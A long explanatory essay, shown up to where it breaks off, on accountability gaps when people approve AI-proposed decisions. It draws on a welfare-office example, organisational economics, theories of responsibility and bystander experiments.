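# Accountability gaps in human-in-the-loop AI systems when authority and consequence are separated

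## What separating authority from consequence means

Many organisations, including welfare agencies, hospitals, insurers, armies and software companies, use AI systems to propose some decisions that a person must approve before they take effect. This arrangement is meant to ensure that somebody can stop a bad decision and that somebody will answer for it. These two guarantees are easily separated, though people tend to treat them as one. A reviewer with the power to reject a decision may lose nothing by approving a bad one, while the person who suffers the result, or takes the blame for it, may never have had a real chance to prevent it. This separation of authority from consequence is much older than AI.

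Suppose a cleaner claims a housing benefit. A model reads her documents, mistakes two payslips from one employer for two jobs, and recommends refusal. A caseworker can overrule the model, but he has 90 claims to close in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves five minutes for each. Reading a file properly takes twenty, so he accepts the recommendation. On Friday his supervisor signs the week's decisions as a batch, from a list that gives names and outcomes but no documents. At the end of the month a committee releases all the decisions after seeing that the overall refusal rate is about what it expected. The cleaner is refused the benefit, falls behind with her rent, and loses her flat.

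### Authority on paper and in practice

The caseworker is a human in the loop. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the term as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and they acknowledge that this is narrow because people also shape such systems in many other ways. A slightly wider definition suits this example better, in which a human in the loop is a person whose approval or possible intervention stands between an automated output and its effect. This includes the supervisor and the committee. It also covers very different jobs, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) separates into trivial monitoring, a single action at the end point, and involved interaction with the system. Everyone in the benefit office has the second kind of job. The caseworker works from an approval queue, a stream of items that each wait for a yes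 or no.

All three layers have formal authority, the recognised right to approve, change or stop an action. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, set this right apart from real authority, by which they mean effective control over the decision, and they built a small model of how the two drift apart. A superior learns enough to judge the options with probability E. A subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior picks the option she likes best, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how well their interests agree. With g(E) as the cost of informing herself, her expected payoff is

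E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The middle term represents rubber-stamping, in which the principal approves a proposal she cannot judge. This is sensible, since on average the proposal is better for her than doing nothing or choosing blindly. But the more work she has, the less she can learn about each item, and the more often whoever drafted the proposal makes the real decision, even if the organisation chart stays the same. In the benefit office, the caseworker could read at most about 22 of his 90 files, so his E is at most about a quarter. Aghion and Tirole had in mind human subordinates with careers and preferences of their own. If a model takes the subordinate's place, α would have to represent how closely the model's scoring matches what the office is supposed to decide.

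*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. It rules out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's input by default. Self-control includes being able to keep one's attention on the task, and a dull enough job can make that too hard for an ordinary person. Here, effective authority means formal authority together with the time, information, skill and protection needed to use it. Protection is included because a caseworker who gets a bad appraisal for every score he overrules cannot safely use his right to overrule. Intentions are separate, because a person may have everything needed to stop a bad decision and simply not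 care.

Rubber-stamping, then, is approving a decision without an examination that could have changed it. The supervisor could study her Friday list carefully and still be rubber-stamping, because nothing on the list could reveal a misread payslip. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies a similar test to judge whether human involvement in an automated decision is meaningful. It asks whether the person can really influence the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, worried in a comment to the ICO that the regulator's guidance would leave a loophole for systems that make every decision that matters while a human presses a button.

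More time would not fix all of this, because people are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, in place of their own check. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes how some doctors using software that warns of dangerous prescriptions miss an error because no alert appeared, while others avoid a suitable medicine because of a false alert. It also reports that some people follow wrong advice even after looking up information that could have shown it was wrong. Automation bias also occurs with newer systems. In a randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, physicians working with a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

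### Accountability, and the words people confuse with it

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or a journalist. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Publishing figures does not amount to accountability, because nobody in particular has to read them or ask questions about them.

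Bovens also asks what the actor has to account for. The caseworker in the benefit office has to account for his speed, but nobody asks him whether the cleaner's claim was good. If he closes too few claims in a week, he must explain himself to his supervisor, who questions him, judges him, and writes his appraisal, so all three parts of the accountability relation are present.

Bovens distinguishes accountability, which looks back at conduct, from control, which includes anything that steers conduct in advance, such as orders, budgets and rules. A required signature is a control that determines who may approve a decision, but not whether anyone will later have to defend the approval. Accountability can also shape conduct in advance, because officials who expect hard questions later tend to adjust what they do. This anticipation is the main reason to think that a reviewer's exposure to consequences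 affects the quality of the review. Consequence here means whatever a person gains or loses from the outcome, either by suffering the harm or through pay, discipline, liability or blame.

Responsibility is a broader and vaguer term than accountability. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's distinction between four senses of the word: the duties of a role, having caused an outcome, having the capacities of a responsible agent, and liability. An official can be responsible in several of these senses without anyone questioning her. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, knowledge and self-control are jointly sufficient for moral responsibility, so a person who has all three is responsible even if there is no forum to answer to.

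Liability is a legal duty to pay or undergo a penalty. The city could compensate the cleaner out of its insurance without any official explaining anything. Blame requires even less procedure, since a newspaper can name the caseworker before anyone has asked what the committee knew. The field loses track of these distinctions. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and found that the literature treats accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability (the capacity to give reasons for a system's output) or liability. The literature also refers to human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

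### Two mismatches

Setting effective authority against consequence gives four positions, all of which exist around the benefit office or could.

| | Bears a consequence | Bears no consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Has effective authority** | A caseworker with time to read the file, who must defend each refusal before an appeal panel | A committee that could correct the model and never hears what became of the claimants |
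| **Lacks effective authority** | The cleaner who loses her flat, or a rushed caseworker who takes the blame for it | The clerk who posts the letters |

The committee has authority without consequence. Its members could have asked for twenty files, found the payslip error in an afternoon and suspended the model, but they lose nothing for not having done so. Such a position is not always a defect. A judge should not gain or lose money by the sentence she passes, and that independence is part of why she is worth trusting. She must still give reasons, and a higher court can overturn her decision. A decision-maker can therefore be held accountable without having a personal stake in the outcome.

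Two groups of people can bear the consequences of a decision without real authority over it. People affected by the decision have no part in making it, while operators have a formal part and can be blamed for the result. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold a human in the loop responsible if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A doctor who treats software output as one piece of information among several might qualify. A human without those means is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs legal and moral blame. When this protects the system and the people behind it, Elish calls the human a moral crumple zone. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by giving people responsibility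 for preventing harm without the agency to do it.

One mismatch can reinforce the other. If the city disciplines the caseworker, the public has someone to blame and the committee faces little scrutiny. An accountability gap exists when nobody who could have prevented a harm has to explain it or face a consequence, so punishing someone who could not have prevented it leaves the gap in place and makes it harder to see. Several layers of approval also create the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed.

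### The philosophers' responsibility gap

The similar phrase "responsibility gap" has a different meaning in philosophy. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when machines keep learning in use, there is a growing class of their actions over which nobody, including their makers and operators, has enough control to be justly responsible. He held that to be responsible for something, a person must know the relevant facts and have control over what happens. One of his examples is a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

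In a responsibility gap of this kind, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, whereas in an accountability gap somebody may meet them but never has to answer for what happened. If the benefit model had picked up its payslip error overnight from new data, in a way that no reasonable test would have caught, that would be a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. If a tester had instead described the error in a memo to the committee in March, there would be people who knew and could have acted, but no forum to make them answer for it. The two cases can look identical from outside, and the committee has an obvious interest in describing an accountability gap as a responsibility gap.

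Later literature draws the contrast less sharply. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identify four responsibility gaps and count accountability gaps among them. Only their culpability gap, where people have a legitimate excuse because they could not have foreseen or avoided the harm, matches Matthias's idea. Their public accountability gap, in which citizens cannot get an explanation for an agency's decision, is much closer to the benefit office example. They also point out that bureaucracies and companies could produce culpability gaps before machine learning existed. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, are less worried about the culpability gap. They observe that bridges sometimes collapse with nobody to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. That seems right about bridges, but somebody has to establish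 that the builders took those precautions, which requires an inquiry with the power to question them.

### Why AI makes it worse

Having a competent person check every output would address both gaps, but it would usually defeat the purpose of using the machine. Matthias rejected this remedy in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, because if an expert could check each diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. The same applies to offices that do have experts, because they usually buy the machine to get through more work than the experts can.

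Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains the difficulty in terms of marginal cost. One more AI output costs very little, but accountability for it requires attention to the particular case. A disputed diagnosis or a denied benefit may need individual examination even if a system produced it in bulk. As use grows, the reviewer still signs the form but has less capacity to examine what is on it. If a faster model sends the caseworker 900 claims a day instead of 90, he has thirty seconds for each, and the share he could read properly falls from a quarter to one in forty, though his formal authority is unchanged. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls failures of this sort "fictional human oversight."

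The work of checking also tends to fall to someone other than the person who saved time by using the system. *AI Debt* (2026) finds that it falls to judges, teachers, managers and administrative staff, who must correct or reject what others passed on without enough verification. Growth in output can therefore separate authority from consequence, as when a manager decides to produce more and the people who receive the output lose hours checking it.

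However, the amount of review need not grow in proportion to output. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks at aggregate results over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. A random sample of a few hundred files would reveal a common payslip error about as well in a large city as in a small one, and software can do some of the searching. Sampling is much less likely to catch rare errors, and it helps only if the findings reach someone who can change the model. It also doesn't help a claimant whose file fell outside the sample, who still needs a person with twenty minutes to review it and the power to pay her.

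## How management theory treats decisions made at others' risk

Management writers addressed the separation of authority from consequence more than a century ago, and at first they forbade it. Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer, published his main work in a professional journal in 1916 and as a book a year later, according to Voxted's *100 years of Henri Fayol*. Fayol thought it a mistake to treat authority as separate from responsibility. *General Principles of Management (Henri Fayol)* explains that by responsibility he meant sanction, the reward or penalty that goes with the use of power.

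The committee in the benefit office clearly violates this rule, the parity of authority and responsibility, because it has power and faces no sanction. The rule gives less guidance on the caseworker. Fayol wrote that responsibility arises wherever someone exercises authority, which leaves open whether a boss may penalise a person who has hardly any authority. Accountants address that case with the controllability principle. Gay, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments*, state that superiors should hold subordinates responsible only for what the subordinates can control. Under this principle, if the city digs up the road outside a shop and sales collapse, the shop's manager should keep her bonus.

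### Answering for more than one controls

Firms often ignore the principle, even though it sounds hard to argue with. In *Accountability and Control as Catalysts for Strategic Exploration and Exploitation*, Simons (2010) pooled 102 field studies that compared what people controlled with what they had to answer for. The two matched closely in only a few tasks and functions. In most cases people answered for more than they controlled, a difference that Simons calls the "entrepreneurial gap".

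Simons thinks senior managers want this gap between accountability and control because it pushes people to innovate. Someone who answers for customer satisfaction but doesn't run the warehouse has to persuade the people who do. Simons and Dávila (2021), in *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change*, followed the German company Henkel from 2008 to 2013 and found that its senior managers had deliberately misaligned control and accountability to stimulate initiative while introducing a new strategy. Zureich (2023), in *The (Un)Controllability Principle*, offers another reason the gap might help. Employees who concentrate on their own goals ignore information that seems irrelevant to those goals, so making them answer for something like a colleague's performance gets them to learn from it. A decision-making experiment supported the theory.

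Elided Branches (2015), a blog on managing engineers, warns that the gap turns into office politics when peers compete for scarce resources and their bosses grade them on different outcomes. In four experiments, Gay and colleagues found that superiors and subordinates can also disagree about what a person controls. This disagreement would be easy to predict in the benefit office, because the supervisor knows that the caseworker can overrule the model, while the caseworker knows that he has only five minutes.

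Simons's argument seems good for managers who have spare time and colleagues to persuade. It applies poorly to a reviewer who spends his day on 90 separate approvals, because he has no opportunity to turn extra accountability into extra influence. It also doesn't justify the position of the committee, which has the opposite problem of controlling more than it answers for.

### What a share of the outcome does

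Moral hazard is economists' term for the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. If a committee is careless because it loses nothing, one remedy is to give its members a share of the result. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed why this remedy is weak when a group shares the result.

Suppose a team of reviewers splits equally whatever money its work saves. An extra hour of careful reading saves £120, and a reviewer would need at least £40 to make the effort worthwhile, so the group gains £80 from every such hour. In a team of two, a reviewer receives £60 of the saving and does the reading, but in a team of ten she would receive only £12, so she doesn't. If all ten reviewers skip the extra hour for this reason, the team forgoes £800.

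Effort usually comes in degrees, and the same thing happens there. Let each member's effort e add e to the joint output and cost that member e²/2. The best level for the group is e = 1, where one more unit of effort costs as much as it produces. But a member who receives only 1/n of what she adds will stop at

e = 1/n

In a team of two, each member makes half the efficient effort, and the team gets 75% of the possible surplus. In a team of ten, each makes a tenth of the efficient effort, and the team gets 19%.

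Holmström proved that no rule that always divides exactly the total output among the members can lead them all to choose the efficient effort. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* sketches the core of the proof. If everyone starts at the efficient level and one member slacks off just enough to lower output by £1, she saves about £1 worth of effort, so the rule must cut her pay by about £1 to deter her. Nobody can see who slacked, so the rule must cut every member's pay by that amount whenever output falls by £1. With n members, the cuts would total about £n, but a rule that always pays out the whole output can cut only £1 in total.

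The proof assumes that people can observe the joint result but not individual effort, that output varies smoothly with effort, and that the members deal with each other only once. Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider, a principal who can keep some of the money when output falls short. This works if the members are indifferent to risk, but Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that it generally doesn't if they dislike risk. In that case, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad result, can sometimes produce efficient effort without an outsider, though few benefit offices would adopt one.

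Two other ways out are less brutal. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams*, a 2017 paper on cooperation in teams, notes that repeated dealings can also solve the basic problem, since colleagues who will meet again can reward and punish each other. And *The O-ring theory* describes production in which one person's slacking spoils the whole product, so that nobody can hide behind the others' work. Layers of approval are close to the reverse of this. Their purpose is to catch each other's misses, so a reviewer who skips a file will usually see nothing go wrong. (Whether people really do check less when others are checking too is something experimenters have tested directly.)

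Holmström's result therefore conflicts with the parity rule. His outsider is useful partly because she does none of the work, and he concluded that firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships that share everything. The benefit office's reviewers are worse off than his ten team members because they are on salaries and get no share of what careful reading saves.

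### Approval as a remedy for separation

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, tried to explain why so many organisations survive even though the people who run them bear little of the financial risk of their decisions. That risk falls on the "residual claimants", such as shareholders, who get whatever is left after the organisation has paid everyone what it promised them.

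Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: proposing it (initiation), choosing whether to go ahead (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring how well the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly (monitoring). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They hypothesise that when the people who manage decisions don't bear the residual risk, organisations that survive will give management and control to different people. For example, a plant manager may propose and build a furnace, but head office approves the money and later checks whether the furnace paid for itself.

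Small firms don't need to separate the people who propose decisions from those who approve and check them. One or two people have the knowledge needed to run a bakery, so it's efficient for the baker to do all three, and the safeguard is that she loses her own money if she's wrong. This arrangement becomes inefficient as organisations grow. A large firm that insisted on it would have to choose decision-makers for their wealth and willingness to bear risk as well as their skill. Those people would have too much of their money in the firm, and Fama and Jensen expect them to turn down risky projects that would have been good for it.

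A layer of approval is a remedy for an existing separation between making decisions and bearing their risk. But the approver usually doesn't bear the residual risk either, so the remedy adds one more person deciding at others' risk. Fama and Jensen recognise this, and they rely on hierarchies, on colleagues who notice each other's work, and on a board at the top that can fire the managers. Outside directors receive little direct pay for their board work, but most of them are managers or decision-makers in other large organisations, and their value there drops if the company they oversee ends in a takeover. Fama and Jensen also expect boards to protect top managers from reprisals by one another, because otherwise managers would stop sharing information.

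Under this scheme, the benefit office's model initiates decisions, the caseworker ratifies them, the payment system implements them, and the committee monitors them. But monitoring means measuring how well people decide, and a refusal rate doesn't distinguish a correct refusal from one based on a misread payslip. The office has therefore kept the ratification part of decision control but mostly lost the monitoring part.

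Investors can also protect themselves by leaving. A shareholder who distrusts the managers can sell, and a mutual fund investor can demand her money back, which takes assets out of the managers' control. The cleaner can't take her housing claim to a competing city. Fama and Jensen limit their analysis to private organisations that depend on voluntary contracts, so I would be wary of using it to argue that a public agency's approval chain must work because it has lasted.

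### Whom to blame when many have approved

Fama and Jensen studied who should approve a decision, while Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), considered whom to blame after many people have approved a bad one. His argument starts from the difficulty of assigning that blame, which he named the problem of many hands and held to exist even in principle.

One common answer is to blame whoever is highest in the chain of authority. Thompson rejects this because leaders have imperfect control over their subordinates and would be blamed for things they could not have stopped. In a later version of the argument (*Responsibility for Failures of Government*, 2014), he also objects that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for anyone else responsible often ends there.

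The other common answer is to blame the organisation, or everyone in it equally. This ignores degrees of responsibility, so an official who fought a policy is held as responsible as the one who pushed it through. Thompson accepts fining an organisation but objects to stopping there, since individuals inside it will still bear much of the cost and have to make the repairs.

Thompson holds an individual official responsible for an outcome if something she did or failed to do was a cause of it, and if she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. His causal test is deliberately weak, requiring only that the outcome would not have happened without her. This makes her one cause among many and does not measure her share.

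The main task is then to separate good excuses from bad ones, and Thompson (2017) assesses several in *Designing Responsibility*. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" would excuse the caseworker, the supervisor and every committee member, leaving nobody responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if, supposing nothing else had been enough to cause the outcome, the outcome would not have happened without it. "I didn't know" fails when a competent official should have expected mistakes of that sort. The committee did not need to foresee a misread payslip, only that people given five minutes for a twenty-minute job would miss things. "I had no choice" usually means that all the choices were unpleasant. The caseworker could not have read all 90 files, but perhaps he could have told someone so, and his responsibility is roughly limited to that.

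Thompson is more lenient about the excuse "it's not my job", which he thinks is fair most of the time. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988), a review of Thompson's book on political ethics, retells his example of George Ball, who used that excuse when asked why he had not resigned over the escalation of the Vietnam War. Ball's official duties concerned Western Europe, but President Johnson had also made him a special adviser on Vietnam, which weakens the excuse. Officials also remain responsible for what they did in earlier posts. Thompson doesn't much blame Abe Beame for what he had to do as mayor of New York to control the city's fiscal crisis, but he does blame him for the accounting practices behind it, because Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director.

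Dobel worries that a strong sense of personal responsibility can also encourage officials to go around the rules, as Oliver North did in the Iran-Contra affair. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks the benefit law is unjust might start approving every claim. Dobel answers that officials should have to defend their personal judgments in public, which is sensible but again requires a forum.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that Thompson concluded too quickly that there is a difficulty in principle. Their later work is more mixed. One case they discuss, from the philosopher Philip Pettit, fits the benefit office well. Suppose a committee of three will release a model only if it is accurate, lawful and affordable. One member doubts that it's accurate, another that it's lawful, and the last that it's affordable. Each question passes by two votes to one, so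 the committee releases a model that every member thinks it should have rejected. Pettit concludes that no individual is responsible.

Braham and van Hees prove in *Voids or Fragmentation* that if no single person can dictate the outcome, a procedure can rule out cases where no one is responsible only by allowing responsibility to fragment. Different people are then responsible for different features of the result. This may be less bad than it sounds. The caseworker would answer for not opening the file, the supervisor for signing a list without documents, and the committee for setting the pace. Thompson similarly recommends describing outcomes more specifically. It is harder to find someone responsible for an oil spill than for skipping a safety check on the well.

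Thompson concedes that even after we blame everyone for exactly what they did, the harm can still be far larger than the sum of their faults. This seems to me the most serious limit of his approach. He proposes appointing particular people in advance to find defects in the organisation's structure and get them repaired, so that someone can be blamed if they don't. He admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more hands. Britain has tried something related in finance, with a rule that names one manager.

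### Accountability sinks

Thompson describes the difficulty of finding the right person. The economist Dan Davies describes organisations in which finding that person would not help, because nothing the victim says can reach them. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he calls the structure responsible an accountability sink. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes him as saying that such a structure works only if it keeps the affected person's feedback from changing how the system operates. The same page gives the example of a hotel company whose head office cuts the cleaning staff. A guest arrives to find no room ready, and the clerk can offer a voucher but cannot tell head office what effect the cuts had.

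In Davies's best-known case, 440 ground squirrels reached Schiphol Airport near Amsterdam in April 1999 on a KLM flight from Beijing without the right import papers. The airport staff knew the import rule but could not change it. According to 250bpm's *Accountability sinks*, they could neither send the animals on to the customer in Athens nor get anyone to correct the error and send them back, so they put all of them into an industrial shredder. KLM later expressed regret and called the outcome unethical, but the New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024) reports that it also maintained its employees had acted "formally correctly" in following government instructions.

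Davies also proposes a "fundamental law" that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This resembles Fayol's parity rule, but Davies means it as a description. It implies that a manager who wants to avoid accountability has a reason to give up discretion by adopting a policy, or now a model, and then attribute decisions to it. The caseworker's signature helps the manager do this by giving the cleaner someone to be angry with who can't alter the model.

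Accountability sinks can also be useful. The Living Library quotes a review in which Davies treats them as reasonable responses to complexity, because standard procedures are the only practical way to recruit on merit or to serve thousands of people consistently. Without those procedures, everything would depend on the discretion of middle managers, which would cause different problems. A reader's comment on *Accountability sinks* adds that people who don't fear punishment may be more willing to make decisions, much as insurance makes people more willing to drive. Both points justify protecting the clerk, but not cutting off the complaint. An office could protect clerks and still let them send cases to someone who can change the policy.

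### Deciders who should have no stake

Some jobs require a decision-maker with no personal stake in the outcome, so the lack of one is not always a defect that needs a remedy. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people for liquor offences and collected his costs only when he convicted them. The US Supreme Court overturned Tumey's conviction because the mayor had both authority over the case and a direct personal stake in the decision.

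The same thinking applies to auditors, who should not own shares in the companies they audit. It also applies inside companies, where accountants advise, as Fama and Jensen mention, that whoever sends out the bills should not also receive or record the payments. An ethics board that reviews a drug trial should not include the drug's investors, even though the patients bear the risk of the board's mistakes.

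Penalizing these people for bad outcomes could distort their decisions, because some mistakes are much easier to see than others. If an ethics board approves a trial that hurts someone, people find out, but if it blocks a trial that would have saved lives, probably nobody does. Penalties for visible harm would therefore make the board too cautious. In the benefit office, they could make caseworkers too harsh, since an auditor can find a wrongly paid claim in the accounts, but a wrongly refused claimant may just go away.

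A judge is held to account mostly by her duty to give reasons and the chance of reversal on appeal, which doesn't affect her salary. She can be removed for misconduct or incapacity, but not for an unpopular ruling. Auditors have to document their work so that others can inspect it, and a regulator can revoke their licence. Reputation also matters, as it does for Fama and Jensen's outside directors. Accountability is often weakest for ethics boards. Researchers can revise a rejected proposal and resubmit it, but patients in an approved trial may have nobody to appeal to.

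Thompson points out that overseers need detailed knowledge of an organisation, and that they get much of it from friends inside, whom they may also have to criticise. An overseer with no such ties might be perfectly impartial but lack the knowledge to notice important problems.

Having a stake in which way a decision goes is different from having a stake in how well one makes it. A judge should have only the second kind, but the caseworker's stake is almost entirely of the first kind, because agreeing with the model is quicker than disagreeing and his appraisal rewards speed. He gains by agreeing, much as the mayor gained by convicting. Paying him a share of the money saved would make this worse. Dropping the quota and requiring him to explain each refusal in writing to an appeal panel with time to read it would bring his incentives closer to a judge's.

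## Experiments on shared checks, group votes and personal accountability

In the benefit office, a caseworker, a supervisor and a committee could each stop a wrong refusal. Three layers should catch more mistakes than one, unless each person checks less carefully because the others are there. Having to answer for a decision should also make people more careful, unless it mainly teaches them to please whoever they answer to. Experimenters have tried to measure these effects in students, nurses, pilots and, most recently, teams of AI agents.

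### Knowing that someone else could act

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act. Darley and Latané ran the classic test in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They started from the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which a newspaper reported that 38 people had watched without helping. Later researchers have disputed that account.

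In Darley and Latané's experiment, a student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with what she thought were other students but were actually recordings. One voice mentioned that he was prone to seizures. Later he began to have one, begged for help, choked and went quiet. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. Darley and Latané varied how many other people she thought were listening, and timed how long she took to leave the room and report the seizure.

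| Others she thought were listening | Students tested | Reported before the voice cut off | Average time (seconds) | Chance that at least one listener would have reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 | 84% |

The last column comes from their formula for the chance that at least one of n people helps, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is the chance that any one of them does. Each student was much less likely to help in a larger group, but more people could help, and the two effects had almost exactly cancelled out by the time the voice cut off. The larger group mainly delayed help. Within 45 seconds, a single listener would have helped about half the time, while a group of five would not have helped at all. An office with the same pattern would pay five reviewers to do the work of one, and they would take longer to do it.

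These numbers come from a few dozen students, and the groups in the last column are hypothetical. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that people who fail to act don't care. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. They seemed to be still deciding what to do. Of 16 measures of personality and background, only the size of the student's home town correlated significantly with how quickly they responded. The students also believed that the presence of others had not affected them, so asking reviewers whether they rely on their colleagues may not reveal much.

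A reviewer has even less to prompt her than these students, who could hear someone choking. She has to open the file before she knows that a payslip was misread and someone needs help.

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple model of this problem, the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one of n reviewers can check a file. Checking lowers her own payoff by c, and a caught error raises every reviewer's payoff by b, whoever catches it. If b is larger than c, each reviewer would rather check than let the error through, but would most like somebody else to check.

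Let q be the chance that a reviewer skips the file. If she checks, she gets b − c for certain. If she skips it, she gets b unless all the others skip it too, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. Suppose all the reviewers behave alike and none of them could gain by changing. The two options must then be worth the same, so q^(n−1) = c/b, and the chance that nobody checks is

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

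If the effort of checking a file is a fifth of the benefit of catching an error, a reviewer working alone always checks. The chance that nobody checks is 4% with two reviewers, about 13% with five and about 17% with ten. Each reviewer checks 80% of the files in a group of two and 16% in a group of ten, so the average file gets about 1.6 checks in either group. The eight extra reviewers add almost no checking and make it more likely that a file gets none.

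The model also has solutions in which one reviewer checks every file and the others check none. This is efficient, but the reviewers need some way to decide who checks, such as a rota or a named duty.

All of this assumes that b is larger than c. If other people bear the loss, b may fall below c, and then nobody checks, however many reviewers there are. The benefit office comes close to this. Finding the payslip error would save the cleaner's home, but the caseworker would gain only a clear conscience and fall another fifteen minutes behind on his quota. Cutting the layers of review from three to one wouldn't help unless the remaining reviewer also had more to gain from checking or less to lose.

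### When no single vote can prevent the harm

Each reviewer in Diekmann's model can prevent the harm alone, but an outvoted committee member can't. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) studied how people behave when they are unlikely to be pivotal, meaning that their own choice probably won't decide the outcome.

In an experiment in Bonn, 124 people chose between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse after watching a video of mice dying in gas. The mice were surplus from laboratory breeding and would all have died without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards. Another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Anyone who chose the money received €10 regardless of what the others did, but one such choice was enough to kill all eight mice, so saving them required every member to refuse the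 money.

Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every mouse in the groups died, but very little of this was due to a change in behaviour. Under the voting rule, a group's mice survived only if all eight members refused the money. If each member had taken it with a probability of 46%, as people did alone, all eight would have refused less than 1% of the time, and nearly every group would still have killed its mice.

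The change in individual behaviour is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Falk and colleagues found a larger change when they replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. The share of people who kept €10 for themselves instead of donating was 39.7% when they decided alone and 58.3% in groups. People chose the money more often when they thought their choice was less likely to matter. But about 18% of those who put that likelihood at zero still refused the money, so some people seem to follow a rule whatever the others do.

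When Falk and colleagues ran an unannounced second round of the charity experiment, the share of participants keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups and by less than one point among people deciding alone. The group members had learned that the donation had failed the first time regardless of their own choice. Someone who works through an approval queue could learn the same lesson over thousands of decisions.

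Falk and colleagues also had 30 groups choose one person at a time, with each person able to see the earlier choices. Overall, 72.1% kept the money, and only two groups made the donation. Once one person had kept it, almost everyone later in the sequence did too. Of the people who went first, 43.3% kept the money, about the same as among people deciding alone, but that share rose to 76.7% in the second round.

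Thompson rejected the excuse that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", but these participants seem to have acted on that excuse. In most approval chains, however, one refusal is enough to stop the action. If the caseworker overrules the model, he saves the cleaner's claim by himself. An office comes closer to the mouse experiment if a committee decides by majority, or if a rejected item goes back into the queue until some reviewer approves it. In that kind of queue, a reviewer has good reason to think her refusal is pointless, and changing the rule would probably do more than appealing to her conscience.

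### Two checkers who miss the same things

If two people each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. The EU's AI Act relies on this logic when it requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications separately. But two checkers often have the same training, look at the same screen and trust each other, so the second is likely to miss the same errors as the first.

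Safety engineers in the nuclear industry have a standard way to estimate the chance that a second checker misses an error that the first has already missed. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the formulas in their handbook of human reliability, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1983 as NUREG/CR-1278. The formulas use N, the chance that the second checker misses an error when she works alone.

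| Dependence between the checkers | Chance that the second also misses it | If N is 10% | Errors that both miss, if each misses 10% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

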